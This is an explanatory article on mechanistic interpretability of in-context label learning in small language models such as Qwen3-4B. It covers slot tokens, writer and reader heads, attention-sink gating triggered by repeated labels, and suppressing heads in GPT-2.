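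Links between demonstrations matter most when some demonstrations are ambiguous. For example, "put → put" could illustrate either the past tense or plain copying. With seven such verbs among ten demonstrations, the full model still got 95% right, but the model without links between demonstrations got 56%. The states at the unambiguous demonstrations depended on the ambiguous ones. When Bakalova and colleagues replaced the states at the unambiguous demonstrations with states from prompts that had no ambiguous verbs, accuracy fell sharply. Earlier tokens therefore help determine the task before the last token reads anything from them.

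### A label and a class in one token

Gao and Gao used prompts like the cooking example, with short sentences in two classes and four to twelve demonstrations. They studied the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are not trained to follow instructions. In most experiments, they patched activations between two prompts that match token for token except in one span, such as one sentence or the query. They tested each chosen set of heads on new prompts and compared it with random heads from the same layers.

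They call the state at a label token a slot. In their account, a slot holds the class of the preceding sentence and the identity of the label, which attention reads through different matrices. The class affects the slot's key, which determines whether a head attends to the slot, and the label's identity affects its value, which determines what the head copies. In the cooking prompt, the slot at the first *foo* would have a key for cooking and a value for *foo*.

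Two changes to the prompt separate the key from the value. One exchanges *foo* and *bar* throughout without changing any sentence's class. As the first section explained, patching the label tokens at every layer reproduces this exchange in any transformer, so only restricted patches are informative. In Qwen3-4B, patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect. Each group of four heads in this model shares keys and values, and 3 of the 72 groups in those layers accounted for about half of the exchange.

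The other change gives one *foo* demonstration a sentence from the opposite class, such as a film review. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats in prompts with six demonstrations. Patching the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. The main text attributes the 2.35 nats to the keys alone, but the paper's full list of effects attributes it to keys and values together. For a cleaner comparison, Gao and Gao patched only the keys or only the values of the eight heads that attend most selectively to the matching labels. The table shows how much each patch moved the margin.

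| Change to the prompt | Keys (nats) | Values (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence changed to the other class | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Both changes to the prompt lower the margin, so a negative number means the patch reproduced some of the effect. The values carried the exchanged labels, and the keys carried the changed class. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length moved the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the effect doesn't come from changing the wording.

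The evidence from Llama is weaker. Changing a sentence's class moved its margin by only 0.23 nats, mostly through the label tokens in layers 7 to 20.

### How the class gets into the label token

A label token starts with no information about its sentence, so attention has to supply it. In Gao and Gao's account, about twenty writer heads in layers 10 to 23 attend from each label to the words of its own sentence. These heads add a vector for the class to the label's state. For a given task, the direction of this vector doesn't depend on which label follows the sentence.

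The twenty strongest writers together accounted for 64–92% of the effect, and none accounted for more than 5%. Ablating six of them did no more damage than ablating six random heads. This evidence suggests that a group of heads act as writers, but it does not show that any particular head is needed.

The models never learned some rules from demonstrations, including rules about parity or a word's third letter. Gao and Gao also tested the effect of adding the class vector by hand. On a parity task, adding it at both the last token and the labels of the query's class raised accuracy from 50% to 71%. Adding it in only one of the two places had little effect. The later layers can evidently use a class that is present in both places, even if the model could not compute that class without help.

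Where the vector is added also matters. In SmolLM3, adding a given amount of the vector at a single layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while spreading the same amount over four layers raised it by 0.56 nats. With twice the amount, the increases were 0.20 nats at a single layer and 0.69 nats over four. Gao and Gao take this as a sign that each layer reworks what earlier components have added.

### How the last token finds the right label

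With twelve demonstrations, Qwen3-4B favoured the right label by an average of 0.68 nats. When Gao and Gao replaced the query with a sentence of the other class, this margin moved by 1.33 nats, so the model favoured the other label. They then kept the original query but replaced the outputs of two heads at the final arrow, one in layer 22 and one in layer 23, with their outputs from the run with the other query. This moved the margin by 0.53 nats, or 40% of the effect of replacing the query. Doing the same with random pairs of heads moved it by less than 0.05 nats.

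When the patch was repeated with the attention queries of layers 24 to 29 held at their original values, only 0.14 nats of the effect remained. With the queries of layers 24 to 35 held, 0.04 nats remained. The two heads therefore affect the answer almost entirely by changing where later heads attend.

This is close to the test that the selection claim requires, because the demonstrations' states stayed the same and a change at the last token moved the model's preference by altering its queries. The shift was too small to reverse the average answer. Patching all attention outputs at the arrow in layers 21 to 29 did reverse it, moving the margin by 1.10 nats, but those outputs include labels that the heads had already copied.

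The experiment also doesn't show that the last token works out the query's class itself. Gao and Gao later found two more heads of this kind, which put 79% and 59% of their attention on the words of the query, and those words may already have contained the class.

The vector that these heads write is almost unrelated to the class vector in the slots, with a cosine similarity of 0.07. The two don't need to be similar, because attention multiplies the last token's state by $W_Q$ and the label's state by $W_K$, then compares the results. Directions that later heads use to match classes accounted for 64% of the squared length of the vector the heads write, compared with 4% for random directions.

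The pair of heads is specific to Qwen3-4B. In SmolLM3 and Llama, the same job is spread over many heads.

### Why does the lookup use so many heads?

About ninety heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-4B attend from the final arrow to the labels whose class matches the query. Gao and Gao call these heads readers. They resemble induction heads, but they match on a class instead of a repeated token.

Ablating twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. That drop is about as large as the average margin on such prompts, so the model had almost no preference left for the right label. Ablating any one reader alone lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats.

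A patching test gives a similar result. When one demonstration's sentence changed class, the outputs of the twenty readers accounted for 1.08 nats of the resulting 1.80-nat effect with the labels *zorp* and *quil*, and 0.54 of 0.95 nats with *foo* and *bar*. Twenty readers accounted for about half of the effect in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3. In Qwen3-4B, about a third of the readers' contribution goes directly to the output scores, and the rest passes through attention heads and MLPs in the last six layers.

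Gao and Gao explain the large number of readers with a limit on how much any one head can add to the answer. For head $i$, the direct contribution to the margin is at most

$$\frac{m_i\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(i)}\,\Delta v\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}{\rho}$$

Here $m_i$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to the slots, $\Delta v$ is the difference between the contents of the two labels' slots, and $W_{OV}^{(i)}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The vector $w$ is the direction in the final state that favours the right label over the other. The model divides the final state by its size, $\rho$, before computing its scores.

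In Qwen3-4B, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats. A margin of 1.3 nats therefore requires at least seven heads, and removing one of them removes only a small part of the margin. When the answer flips, a head's contribution can go from +0.2 to −0.2, so a change of 1.3 nats requires at least four heads. In practice, 14 heads produced half of the change and 46 produced 80%.

Comparisons between models fit this explanation. In a four-layer transformer that Gao and Gao trained from scratch, individual heads had large enough outputs for one or two readers to do the whole lookup. In the Qwen3 family, the largest reader's share of the margin fell from 22% at 0.6 billion parameters to 15% at 8 billion.

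But the limit applies only to direct contributions, and most of the readers' effect passes through later components, which could in principle amplify a single head. Two further tests suggest that limited output is not the whole explanation. Gao and Gao expected that removing the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions would reduce performance by 0.3–0.5 nats. The measured reduction was 0.16 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero.

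In the other test, Gao and Gao removed seventeen of the twenty readers and multiplied the outputs of the remaining three. With *zorp* and *quil*, removing the seventeen made the model's predictions worse by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the outputs of the other three reduced this only to 0.46. Multiplying them by eight made the predictions worse. If limited output were the only reason for having many readers, amplifying three should have made up for removing the rest. Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information that these three lack. They leave open why training spread the work across so many readers.

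### Are the named heads enough?

To test whether the heads they had identified could produce the answer alone, Gao and Gao kept only those heads and the late MLPs at the last token. As the first section described, this test was useless when the other heads' outputs were replaced with averages over ordinary text.

Choosing a replacement is a general problem in such tests. Besides averages, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists zeros, activations from another prompt, and a constant chosen to harm the model's predictions as little as possible. It also notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that replacing activations with averages or with activations from other prompts removes only information that varies between prompts, so whatever all the prompts share stays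 in place.

Gao and Gao therefore took replacements from prompts with the same two labels as the prompt under test. The table shows the margins in Qwen3-4B when each replacement came from a single prompt of this kind. The 79 heads are the 67 from the original test and 12 that they found by screening other heads one at a time. The set of 189 adds 110 heads that matter when the labels are meaningful words.

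| Heads kept at the last token | *foo* / *bar* (nats) | *zorp* / *quil* (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The 79 heads did much better than random heads. Gao and Gao say the 79 heads preserve about 60% of the margin, which is right for *zorp* and *quil* (59%) but too high for *foo* and *bar* (49%).

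An error in their first version shows how much the replacement matters. For each *foo*/*bar* prompt, the replacement came from the next prompt in the dataset, which contained the same sentences with different made-up labels. The supposedly removed heads could therefore still supply evidence about the right answer. The 79 heads scored 0.49 nats above the full model with this replacement and 0.28 nats below it with the corrected one.

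The 189 heads have the opposite problem, because they outperform the model they are supposed to explain. A common measure of how well a set of heads $C$ reproduces a model $M$ is faithfulness, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines as

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the average score, here the margin, and $\emptyset$ means that no heads remain. A perfect set scores 1. The 189 heads score about 2.3 with either pair of labels. They are enough to produce the right answer, but they exaggerate the model's confidence because many of the heads left out work against it.

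The test also covers only the choice of label, not the recognition of which labels are allowed. All the replacement prompts for a *foo*/*bar* prompt have *foo* and *bar* as their labels, so the replaced heads can still supply the fact that the answer is one of those two words, and the named heads only have to choose between them.

Gao and Gao replaced outputs only at the last token and left all heads intact at earlier tokens, so their test doesn't show how the slots arise. Evidence for the writers has to come from the patching experiments. The heads at the query's words were also intact and could have compared the query with the demonstrations before the last token did, although the experiment with two heads in layers 22 and 23 suggests that much of the matching happens at the arrow.

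### Which tasks does the lookup explain?

The lookup depends on the last token attending more to some demonstrations than to others. Bakalova and colleagues tested for this preference in their five tasks by replacing the keys or queries on the links from the outputs to the last token with ones from other valid prompts. Accuracy barely changed, so the last token was not relying on the demonstrations most similar to the query.

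The difference probably comes from the tasks. In a prompt about capitals, every demonstration illustrates the same rule, so "France → Paris" is as useful as "Japan → Tokyo" when the query is Canada. In the cooking prompt, a film review supplies the wrong label, so the last token has to select which demonstrations to use. In Bakalova and colleagues' tasks, replacing the activations carried from the outputs to the last token with those from other correct pairs did no harm, but using mismatched pairs such as "France → London" ruined performance on every task except athletes and sports. The last token seems to collect a rule in these tasks, as the work on function vectors would suggest, whereas it collects a label in Gao and Gao's.

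Gao and Gao found no step in their models that resembled fitting a rule to the examples. They found readers in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their evidence covers prompts with two classes, short sentences, mostly one-token labels and at most twelve demonstrations. They did not study instructions, long answers or tasks that link many classes to labels. The lookup also seems to work only for classes that the model already represents. In every task the models failed to learn, a linear probe could not recover the class from the arrow's state at any layer.

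## What turns the lookup on and off?

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. Gao and Gao found that Qwen3-4B retrieves labels mainly when some label has already appeared twice. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. Repetition seems to matter apart from any other help the extra demonstrations give, because the model also retrieved a label that had appeared only once, as long as the other labels repeated.

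The proposed explanation is that a signal in the last token's state draws attention away from the attention sink, which leaves the reader heads more attention for labels. This signal is the most direct evidence of a gate at the last token, but part of its origin and much of its effect have not been traced.

### How the sink competes with the labels

In attention, a position's logit is its match score before the softmax. Only differences between logits matter, so the logit of a label from the wrong class can be set to zero. Suppose a prompt has $N$ labels, and $n$ of them match the query's class. Each matching label has logit $L$ and contributes $e^L$ to the softmax total, while each non-matching label contributes $e^0 = 1$. The sink has logit $S$ and contributes $e^S$, and all other tokens together contribute $R$. The share of attention on the matching labels is then

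$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N-n) + R + e^{S}}$$

In a hypothetical prompt, six of 12 labels match. Each matching label has a logit of 2, each other label has a logit of 0, the sink has a logit of 4, and all other tokens get no attention. The matching labels contribute $6e^2 \approx 44.3$, the other labels 6 and the sink $e^4 \approx 54.6$, so the matching labels get $44.3/104.9$, or about 0.42 of the attention. If the sink logit falls by 3.25, the sink contributes only 2.1, and the matching labels' share rises to about 0.85.

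The share of the non-matching labels also roughly doubles, from 0.06 to 0.11. Each matching label still gets 7.4 times as much attention as each non-matching one. So lowering the sink logit increases the head's total attention to the labels without changing how that attention is divided among them.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that every softmax head with a sink contains a gate of this kind. If the value stored at the sink is close to zero, the head's output equals what it would read from the other positions alone, multiplied by

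$$1 - A_{\text{sink}} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} e^{\ell_j} - S\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\ell_j$ is the logit of position $j$. In the example, this factor rises from 0.48 to 0.96.

The formula for $m$ is only algebra, so the assumption to test is that a head's logits stay the same when the prompt changes. Gao and Gao fitted each head's constants on prompts with twelve demonstrations and two to six classes. The fit can't separate $R$ from $e^S$ because they appear only as a sum. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama. This isn't a demanding test, because the fit has two adjustable quantities and only four class counts to match.

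Predicting attention on new prompts was harder. With one label per class, the formula's median error was 0.07 in Qwen3-4B and 0.04 in Llama. With 18 demonstrations, the median error rose to 0.15 in Qwen3-4B and 0.13 in Llama, so the formula failed by the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set. It predicted too much attention for over 90% of the heads.

The formula's prediction failed because the logits did not stay fixed. In the worked example, going from six matching labels out of 12 to nine out of 18 would raise their share of attention from 0.42 to 0.51. But one reader in layer 29 gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine. The most selective readers in Qwen3-4B kept 34–36% of their attention on the sink at both prompt lengths. Each head seems to give the matching labels a roughly fixed total amount of attention, so each label gets less when there are more of them.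 Gao and Gao have no explanation for this. The formula is still useful for working out what a lower sink logit does within one prompt.

### The null action

The same reader in layer 29 put 21% of its attention on the sink when four-demonstration prompts had repeated labels, and 91% when no label repeated. Gao and Gao call the second case the null action, in which the readers fall back on the sink and no label gains an advantage.

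Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that for a simple task, softmax forces a head to have a fallback token to attend to when it should output zero. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a head put noticeable attention on ordinary tokens when its output should be zero, their values would have to be nearly zero to keep them from showing up in the output. But then the head couldn't output their average at the trigger. So when the output should be zero, the head has to put its attention on the first token, which contains no content in this task.

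The theorem covers models made only of attention layers. With a single layer, nearly all attention must go to the first token at every position except the trigger. With several layers, the theorem guarantees this in at least one layer and at one position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task without a sink by using ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to add up to one.

Some heads in real language models switch on and off in this way. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Llama 2 7B that is active on code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia text, where it attends mostly to the first token.

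If sinks serve as gates, a model with a separate gate should have fewer of them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch. The sink ratio, a measure of how common sinks are, was 46% in the ordinary model. Giving each head a gate that depended on the token's current state cut it to 6%, and giving each channel of the output a separate gate cut it to 4.5%. Gates with a fixed setting left it at 41–44%, and gates that depended only on position left it at 41%. All of these models predicted text about equally well.

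A gate that can respond to context therefore makes most sinks unnecessary. But Sun and colleagues also found far fewer sinks, with ratios of 1–13%, when they trained models only on predictions with at least about 1,000 tokens of context. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when predicting from nearby ones. So an active sink in a head isn't evidence that the model is checking the prompt for demonstrations.

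Several newer models have replaced the ordinary sink. According to Fu and colleagues, Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by an explicit gate, and GPT-OSS adds a learned constant to the softmax total. The sink's logit in GPT-OSS is constant, so a signal at the last token could not lower it and would have to raise the labels' logits instead. Gao and Gao's three models use ordinary softmax, so the details of their gate may not apply to the newer models.

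### Is the sink really empty?

The null action would do nothing if the sink's value were zero. Fu and colleagues found that the first token's value is close to zero in several models, and that setting it to exactly zero did almost no harm.

Gao and Gao got a different result in Qwen3-4B. This model adds no special token at the start of the input, so the sink is the first word of the prompt. When they set the sink's value to zero in the readers' layers, the margin fell by 0.33 nats on prompts without repeated labels and by only 0.03 on prompts with them. Replacing the value with one from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats. The value that the readers fall back on evidently carries content.

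Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that send the same information to many positions. They found both kinds in one vision transformer, where swapping the values of do-nothing sinks made little difference. By that standard, the sink in Qwen3-4B is not a pure do-nothing sink, though the comparison may not hold because vision transformers have no causal mask. "Null" is therefore accurate in the sense that no label gets copied, but the heads may still write something.

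### A signal for repeated labels

To find what moves the readers off the sink, Gao and Gao compared pairs of prompts that had the same sentences but differed in whether labels repeated. In the cooking prompt from the first section, the labels *foo, bar, bar, foo* would become *foo, bar, vex, baz*. Gao and Gao fitted one direction, which they call the gate, to the difference between the final arrow's states in layer 23. On new pairs, this direction separated the two kinds of prompt every time. The state's average projection onto it was about +18 when labels repeated and −21 when they did not.

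Repetition isn't the only difference between these prompts. In the second, the two cooking sentences have different labels, so the demonstrations no longer agree on an answer. The direction could in principle reflect that disagreement. Tracing it back through the model provides better evidence that it concerns repetition:

1. In layers 1 to 9, sixteen duplicate-token heads attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label, which marks the later copy as a repeat.
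2. In layers 20 to 23, pooling heads at the final arrow attend about evenly to all the labels and bring an average of what they store into the arrow's state.
3. In later layers, the readers form their queries from this state, and the gate direction lowers the sink's logit relative to the matching labels.

Gao and Gao patched the pooling heads' values with those from the other prompt in the pair. This reproduced 93–100% of the difference in the gate, while patching the keys reproduced 3–10%. The pooling heads therefore attend to the labels in much the same way in both prompts, but the values at the labels carry different information.

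The first step accounts for only about half of the signal. Ablating the sixteen duplicate-token heads lowered the projection on prompts with repeated labels from +18.3 to −0.3, roughly halfway to the −21 of prompts without repeats. Ablating sixteen random heads changed it by less than 1. Gao and Gao say they don't know where the other half comes from.

In their full results, ablating the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores moved the projection from −20.9 to −7.4 on prompts *without* repeated labels, where ablating the duplicate-token heads had little effect. Ablating either set of heads removes about half of the gap between prompts with and without repeated labels. Induction heads may therefore account for some of the half that the duplicate-token heads don't explain, by signalling that no earlier copy exists. Ablating both sets together would help to test this.

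### Adding and removing the signal

If the direction is a gate, adding it at the final arrow of a prompt without repeats should shift the readers' attention away from the sink. Gao and Gao added the direction at its natural dose, which is the average difference in projection between paired prompts, and compared the effect with that of adding a random direction of the same length. The table shows the effect on three readers' logits.

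| Reader in layer | Sink relative to matching labels, gate | Same, random direction | Matching relative to other labels, gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | −1.75 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| 28 | −3.25 | −0.17 | +0.34 |
| 29 | −3.65 | −0.19 | +0.48 |

The worked example uses the drop for the reader in layer 28, which is 3.25. These readers are among the most responsive. In the wider group, the average drop was 0.74 at the natural dose and 1.41 at double the dose.

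The direction also slightly increased the readers' preference for matching labels (last column), but this effect was only about a seventh as large as the effect on the sink. When Gao and Gao instead patched in the whole state from the prompt with repeated labels, the sink logit fell by 1.5–3.9 and the preference for matching labels did not improve. So the gate mostly changes how much the readers read, as the formula would suggest.

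The same tendency appears weakly in the model's weights. On average, the gate direction has the right sign to reduce the readers' match with the sink, but the cosine similarity is only −0.03, about twice the size expected of a random direction. In the heads where the effect is clearest, it is about −0.1.

The effect on the answer is harder to account for. Gao and Gao ablated the duplicate-token heads and then added the gate direction by hand, again in prompts without repeats. The margin rose by 0.58 nats at the natural dose and 0.90 at double dose, compared with the untouched model. The layer 29 reader's attention to the sink fell from 91% to 37%. They then removed the direction from the input to twenty readers' queries, but left it everywhere else in the arrow's state. The margin now rose by only 0.43 and 0.61 nats at the same doses. Removing a random direction made no difference.

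By this measure, only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer passes through those readers' queries. Subtracting the 0.15 nats that came from ablating the duplicate-token heads raises the share to 35–39%.

Gao and Gao looked for that route by removing the direction from the queries of every head in layers 23 to 35. In this run, this cancelled about half of the effect, exactly as much as removing it from the twenty readers alone. Removing it from the inputs of the MLPs had no specific effect. They are left with two possibilities: the twenty readers may use the signal in a form that deleting one direction doesn't remove, or many other heads may each respond to it slightly.

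In a small transformer built by hand, with weights set so that every part worked as proposed, removing the gate from the readers' queries cancelled the gate's effect completely. This model shows that the proposed parts could work together as described. The same removal had only a partial effect in Qwen3-4B, which shows that the trained model does something more.

Ablating the duplicate-token heads reduced the gate's projection from +18 to −0.3 in one experiment but only to +13 in a later one on new prompts, and the paper does not explain the difference. In the later experiment, the ablation lowered the margin by 0.28 nats on prompts with repeated labels, and adding the gate back almost exactly reversed the drop. The evidence that the gate affects the answer therefore looks stronger than the evidence for how much of the gate these heads supply.

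All these results use the margin between the right label and another label. They show that the signal helps the model choose between labels when none has repeated. The steering experiments don't show how often the signal makes the model produce a label at all.

### The gate in other models

Gao and Gao fitted a new gate direction for each additional model. Adding this direction to the final arrow raised the margin by 0.53 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.64 nats in Llama. With the duplicate-token heads ablated, removing the direction from the readers' queries reversed 12–46% of the increase in SmolLM3 and 37–79% in Llama, depending on the dose.

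In another respect, Llama's gate is weak, since the model still produced a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. Llama also has a set of heads, identified by their induction scores, that keep readers in its middle layers attending to the sink. Ablating these heads raised the margin by about one nat. The logit measurements in the table above, which are the most direct evidence that the gate works against the sink, were not repeated in Llama.

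The evidence supported a link from duplicate-token heads to behaviour only in Qwen3-4B. Ablating these heads shifted the gate's projection in the expected direction in all three models. However, the margin rose by 0.90 nats in SmolLM3 instead of falling. It fell by 0.39 nats in Llama, but Gao and Gao do not count this as a success because the ablation also destroys other information the heads carry.

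The experiments across Qwen3 sizes are more consistent. In each model, a newly fitted direction perfectly separated prompts with repeated labels from prompts without them in every layer of the upper half. The table shows the change in margin, in nats, from adding the direction to prompts without repeats and from removing it from prompts with repeats.

| Model size | Add, natural dose | Add, double dose | Remove, natural dose | Remove, double dose |
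|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | +1.75 | +1.96 | −1.35 | −2.87 |
| 1.7 billion | +0.95 | +1.71 | −0.69 | −1.68 |
| 4 billion | +0.25 | +0.78 | −0.72 | −1.80 |
| 8 billion | +1.11 | +1.10 | −1.07 | −3.02 |

At the natural dose, adding a random direction changed the margin by at most 0.13 nats. The effect of adding the gate showed no clear trend with model size, though it was largest in the smallest model. The only weak result was at the natural dose in the 4-billion-parameter model, which Gao and Gao analysed in most detail. The confidence interval there included zero. That model's margin on these prompts was already 0.24 nats before the gate was added, so its gate may not have been fully closed.

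### When does training produce a gate?

Transformers can learn labels from demonstrations without a gate. Gao and Gao trained four-layer transformers with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task, in which each "sentence" was three words that shared one hidden class. They drew new labels for every prompt, so the models could not memorise them.

Models trained only on prompts with repeated labels learned the task without a gate, and so did models trained on an even mixture of prompts with and without repeats. They did equally well on both kinds of prompt, and no direction at the final arrow reliably separated prompts with repeats from those without.

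In a third training set, the demonstrations helped only when a label repeated. On prompts without repeats, the correct answer was a random label that was not in the demonstrations, so retrieving a label from them was always a mistake. Four of the five models trained this way learned the task, and all four now treated prompts with and without repeats differently. The table shows one run from each earlier training set and the four successful runs from this one. A push is a step along the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt. Parentheses show the result of an equally long push in a random direction. All figures are margins in nats.

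| Training | Labels repeat | Pushed towards "no repeat" | No label repeats | Pushed towards "repeat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only repeated labels | 10.4 | 10.4 (10.4) | 10.3 | 10.2 (10.3) |
| Mixture | 8.8 | 8.9 (8.8) | 8.8 | 8.7 (8.7) |
| Retrieval penalised, run A | 9.1 | 0.7 (7.0) | 1.8 | 1.8 (1.5) |
| Run B | 9.0 | 1.1 (5.8) | 2.3 | 8.0 (1.8) |
| Run C | 8.7 | 8.1 (7.1) | 2.0 | 4.0 (0.9) |
| Run D, trained half as long | 8.7 | 7.3 (8.2) | 2.0 | 2.9 (1.9) |

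The training data directly rewarded a large difference between the two kinds of prompt, so that difference was expected and the pushes are more informative. In run B, pushing along the direction could turn the lookup on or off. In run A it could only turn the lookup off, and in run C it could only turn it on. In run D, neither push had much more effect than a random one. The models therefore usually developed a signal at the last token that affects retrieval, but a single direction rarely captured all of it.

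Gao and Gao suggest that language models develop a gate for the same reason, since in ordinary text a set of labels that never repeat is poor evidence of a rule worth following. They examined saved checkpoints of two OLMo-2 models, using thirty prompts at each checkpoint, but did not test this explanation by changing a language model's pretraining data.

Both models copied repeated labels from the earliest checkpoint. Sometime between 315 and 839 billion training tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model learned to withhold labels when none had repeated, but it never learned to match labels by class. The 7-billion-parameter model was already withholding labels at 42 billion tokens and could match by class by 630 billion. Withholding came before the lookup it is supposed to control, so it probably develops first as a check on plain copying.

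In the fully trained 1-billion-parameter model from the same set of checkpoints, ablating the duplicate-token heads increased the share of prompts without repeats that got a label from 17% to 73%. These heads therefore help suppress labels in that model, the opposite of their role in Qwen3-4B, which is another reason to be cautious about them.

### Gates in a working-memory task

Research on human memory distinguishes an input gate, which controls what enters working memory, from an output gate, which controls what a person retrieves from it. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (2024), Traylor, Merullo and colleagues looked for both gates in a transformer with two attention layers, two heads per layer and no MLPs.

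The task is adapted from one that psychologists use with people. Each step presents an instruction ("store" or "ignore"), one of two registers, and a symbol. The model must output whether the symbol matches the one last stored in that register. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. The analysed model got every test item right.

The model's input gate was in the attention keys. In the second layer, steps marked "store" received 86.8% of the attention and steps marked "ignore" received 0.4%. When the researchers replaced a stored step's keys with the keys it would have had under "ignore", attention moved away from that step in every test case.

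The output gate was in the query at the current symbol, the last token before the answer. Changing the register in that query moved attention to the step that had last stored something in the other register. No change to the query made the model attend to a step marked "ignore".

Some successful models probably learned another strategy. Traylor and colleagues trained twenty more models from different starting points, and all scored at least 94%. Five scored 100%, and three of those soon passed both patching tests in every case. Some of the others passed as few as 49% of cases on a test.

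Their "output gating" is closer to selecting, in the first section's sense, because the query determines which of two stored items the model uses. Gao and Gao's gate instead makes the readers attend more or less to all the labels together. The input gate also matters for the gatekeeper account, because it is a clear case of earlier tokens blocking information in a way that the last token's query could not reverse.

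### Who holds the gate?

In Gao and Gao's account, the model detects the repetition at the label tokens, before it processes the query. The pooling heads then average over the labels about evenly, so the query probably has little influence on the result. Arguably, then, the last token only acts on what the model has already determined at the labels.

The labels' keys and values remain readable when no label has repeated, unlike the ignored steps in Traylor and colleagues' model, which block access to their own contents. Adding the gate direction at the final arrow, with every earlier state unchanged, was enough to make readers attend to the labels. Removing it from prompts with repeated labels lowered the margin. Random directions had neither effect. The switching claim predicts this result, which would not have occurred if the information had been blocked at an earlier position.

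Earlier tokens supply the evidence that the prompt contains something worth copying, and that evidence affects many heads at once through the last token's state. This supports calling the last token a gatekeeper in a limited sense. Its state adjusts how strongly the model consults the labels, but which label it copies still depends on how the query's class compares with the stored classes.

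## Which components push answers down?

Closing the gate makes the reader heads copy less without pushing down any particular label. Other components lower the logit of a specific answer that the rest of the model is promoting. Most known examples do this to whichever answer is ahead, right or wrong, and only a few seem to depend on the task.

### Negative contributions to a logit

Because the residual stream is a running sum, one can split each logit into contributions from individual components. A component that adds a vector $a$ contributes

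$$c_t = \frac{u_t \cdot a}{\rho}$$

to the logit of token $t$. Here $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector (with the model's fixed scaling folded in) and $\rho$ is the size of the final state. The component suppresses the token if $c_t$ is negative. Its contribution to the margin is its contribution to the right answer minus its contribution to the wrong one.

Suppose that four heads determine the answer to the cooking prompt, where *foo* is right:

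| Head | Logit of *foo* | Logit of *bar* | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| B | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| C | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| D | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Removing head C would raise the margin from 0.8 to 1.5 nats if nothing else changed. Removing head D would also raise the margin, but because D promotes the wrong answer, *bar*. Measuring only the margin therefore doesn't show whether a head suppresses the right answer or promotes the wrong one.

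Gao and Gao broke down the margin by component for Qwen3-4B on prompts with twelve demonstrations. The margin averaged 0.68 nats, with attention in the last six layers contributing +0.66, attention in layers 21 to 29 contributing +0.14, and the late MLPs contributing −0.11. When the query changed class, the margin moved towards the other label, but the MLPs' contribution moved 0.25 nats in the opposite direction. On average, the late MLPs therefore pushed slightly against the right label in both cases.

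### Negative heads in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known suppressing heads, found in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The study tested the model on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave the right name (Mary, in this example) a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, with an average margin of 3.56 nats.

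Three "name mover" heads attend from the last token to Mary and copy the name. Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to the names but lower their scores. To check this, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the negative heads, that name was among the five tokens lowered most in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head.

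These two heads lower the logit of Mary, the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges against confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily.

The model rules out John differently. Four heads attend from the last token to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to the first "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced this signal with one from sentences with unrelated names, the name movers attended more to the first "John". This is selection in the sense used in the first section, though the information that John is the repeated name comes from heads at an earlier position, the second "John".

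McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained why a head would work against the right answer. They studied one of the two negative heads on ordinary web text and found that it mostly does the following:

1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head's query at the last token reflects this prediction, so the head attends back to "love".
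3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

In the sentence about the store, the name movers predict "Mary", and "Mary" occurs earlier in the text, so the head lowers that token's logit, but not enough to change the model's top prediction.

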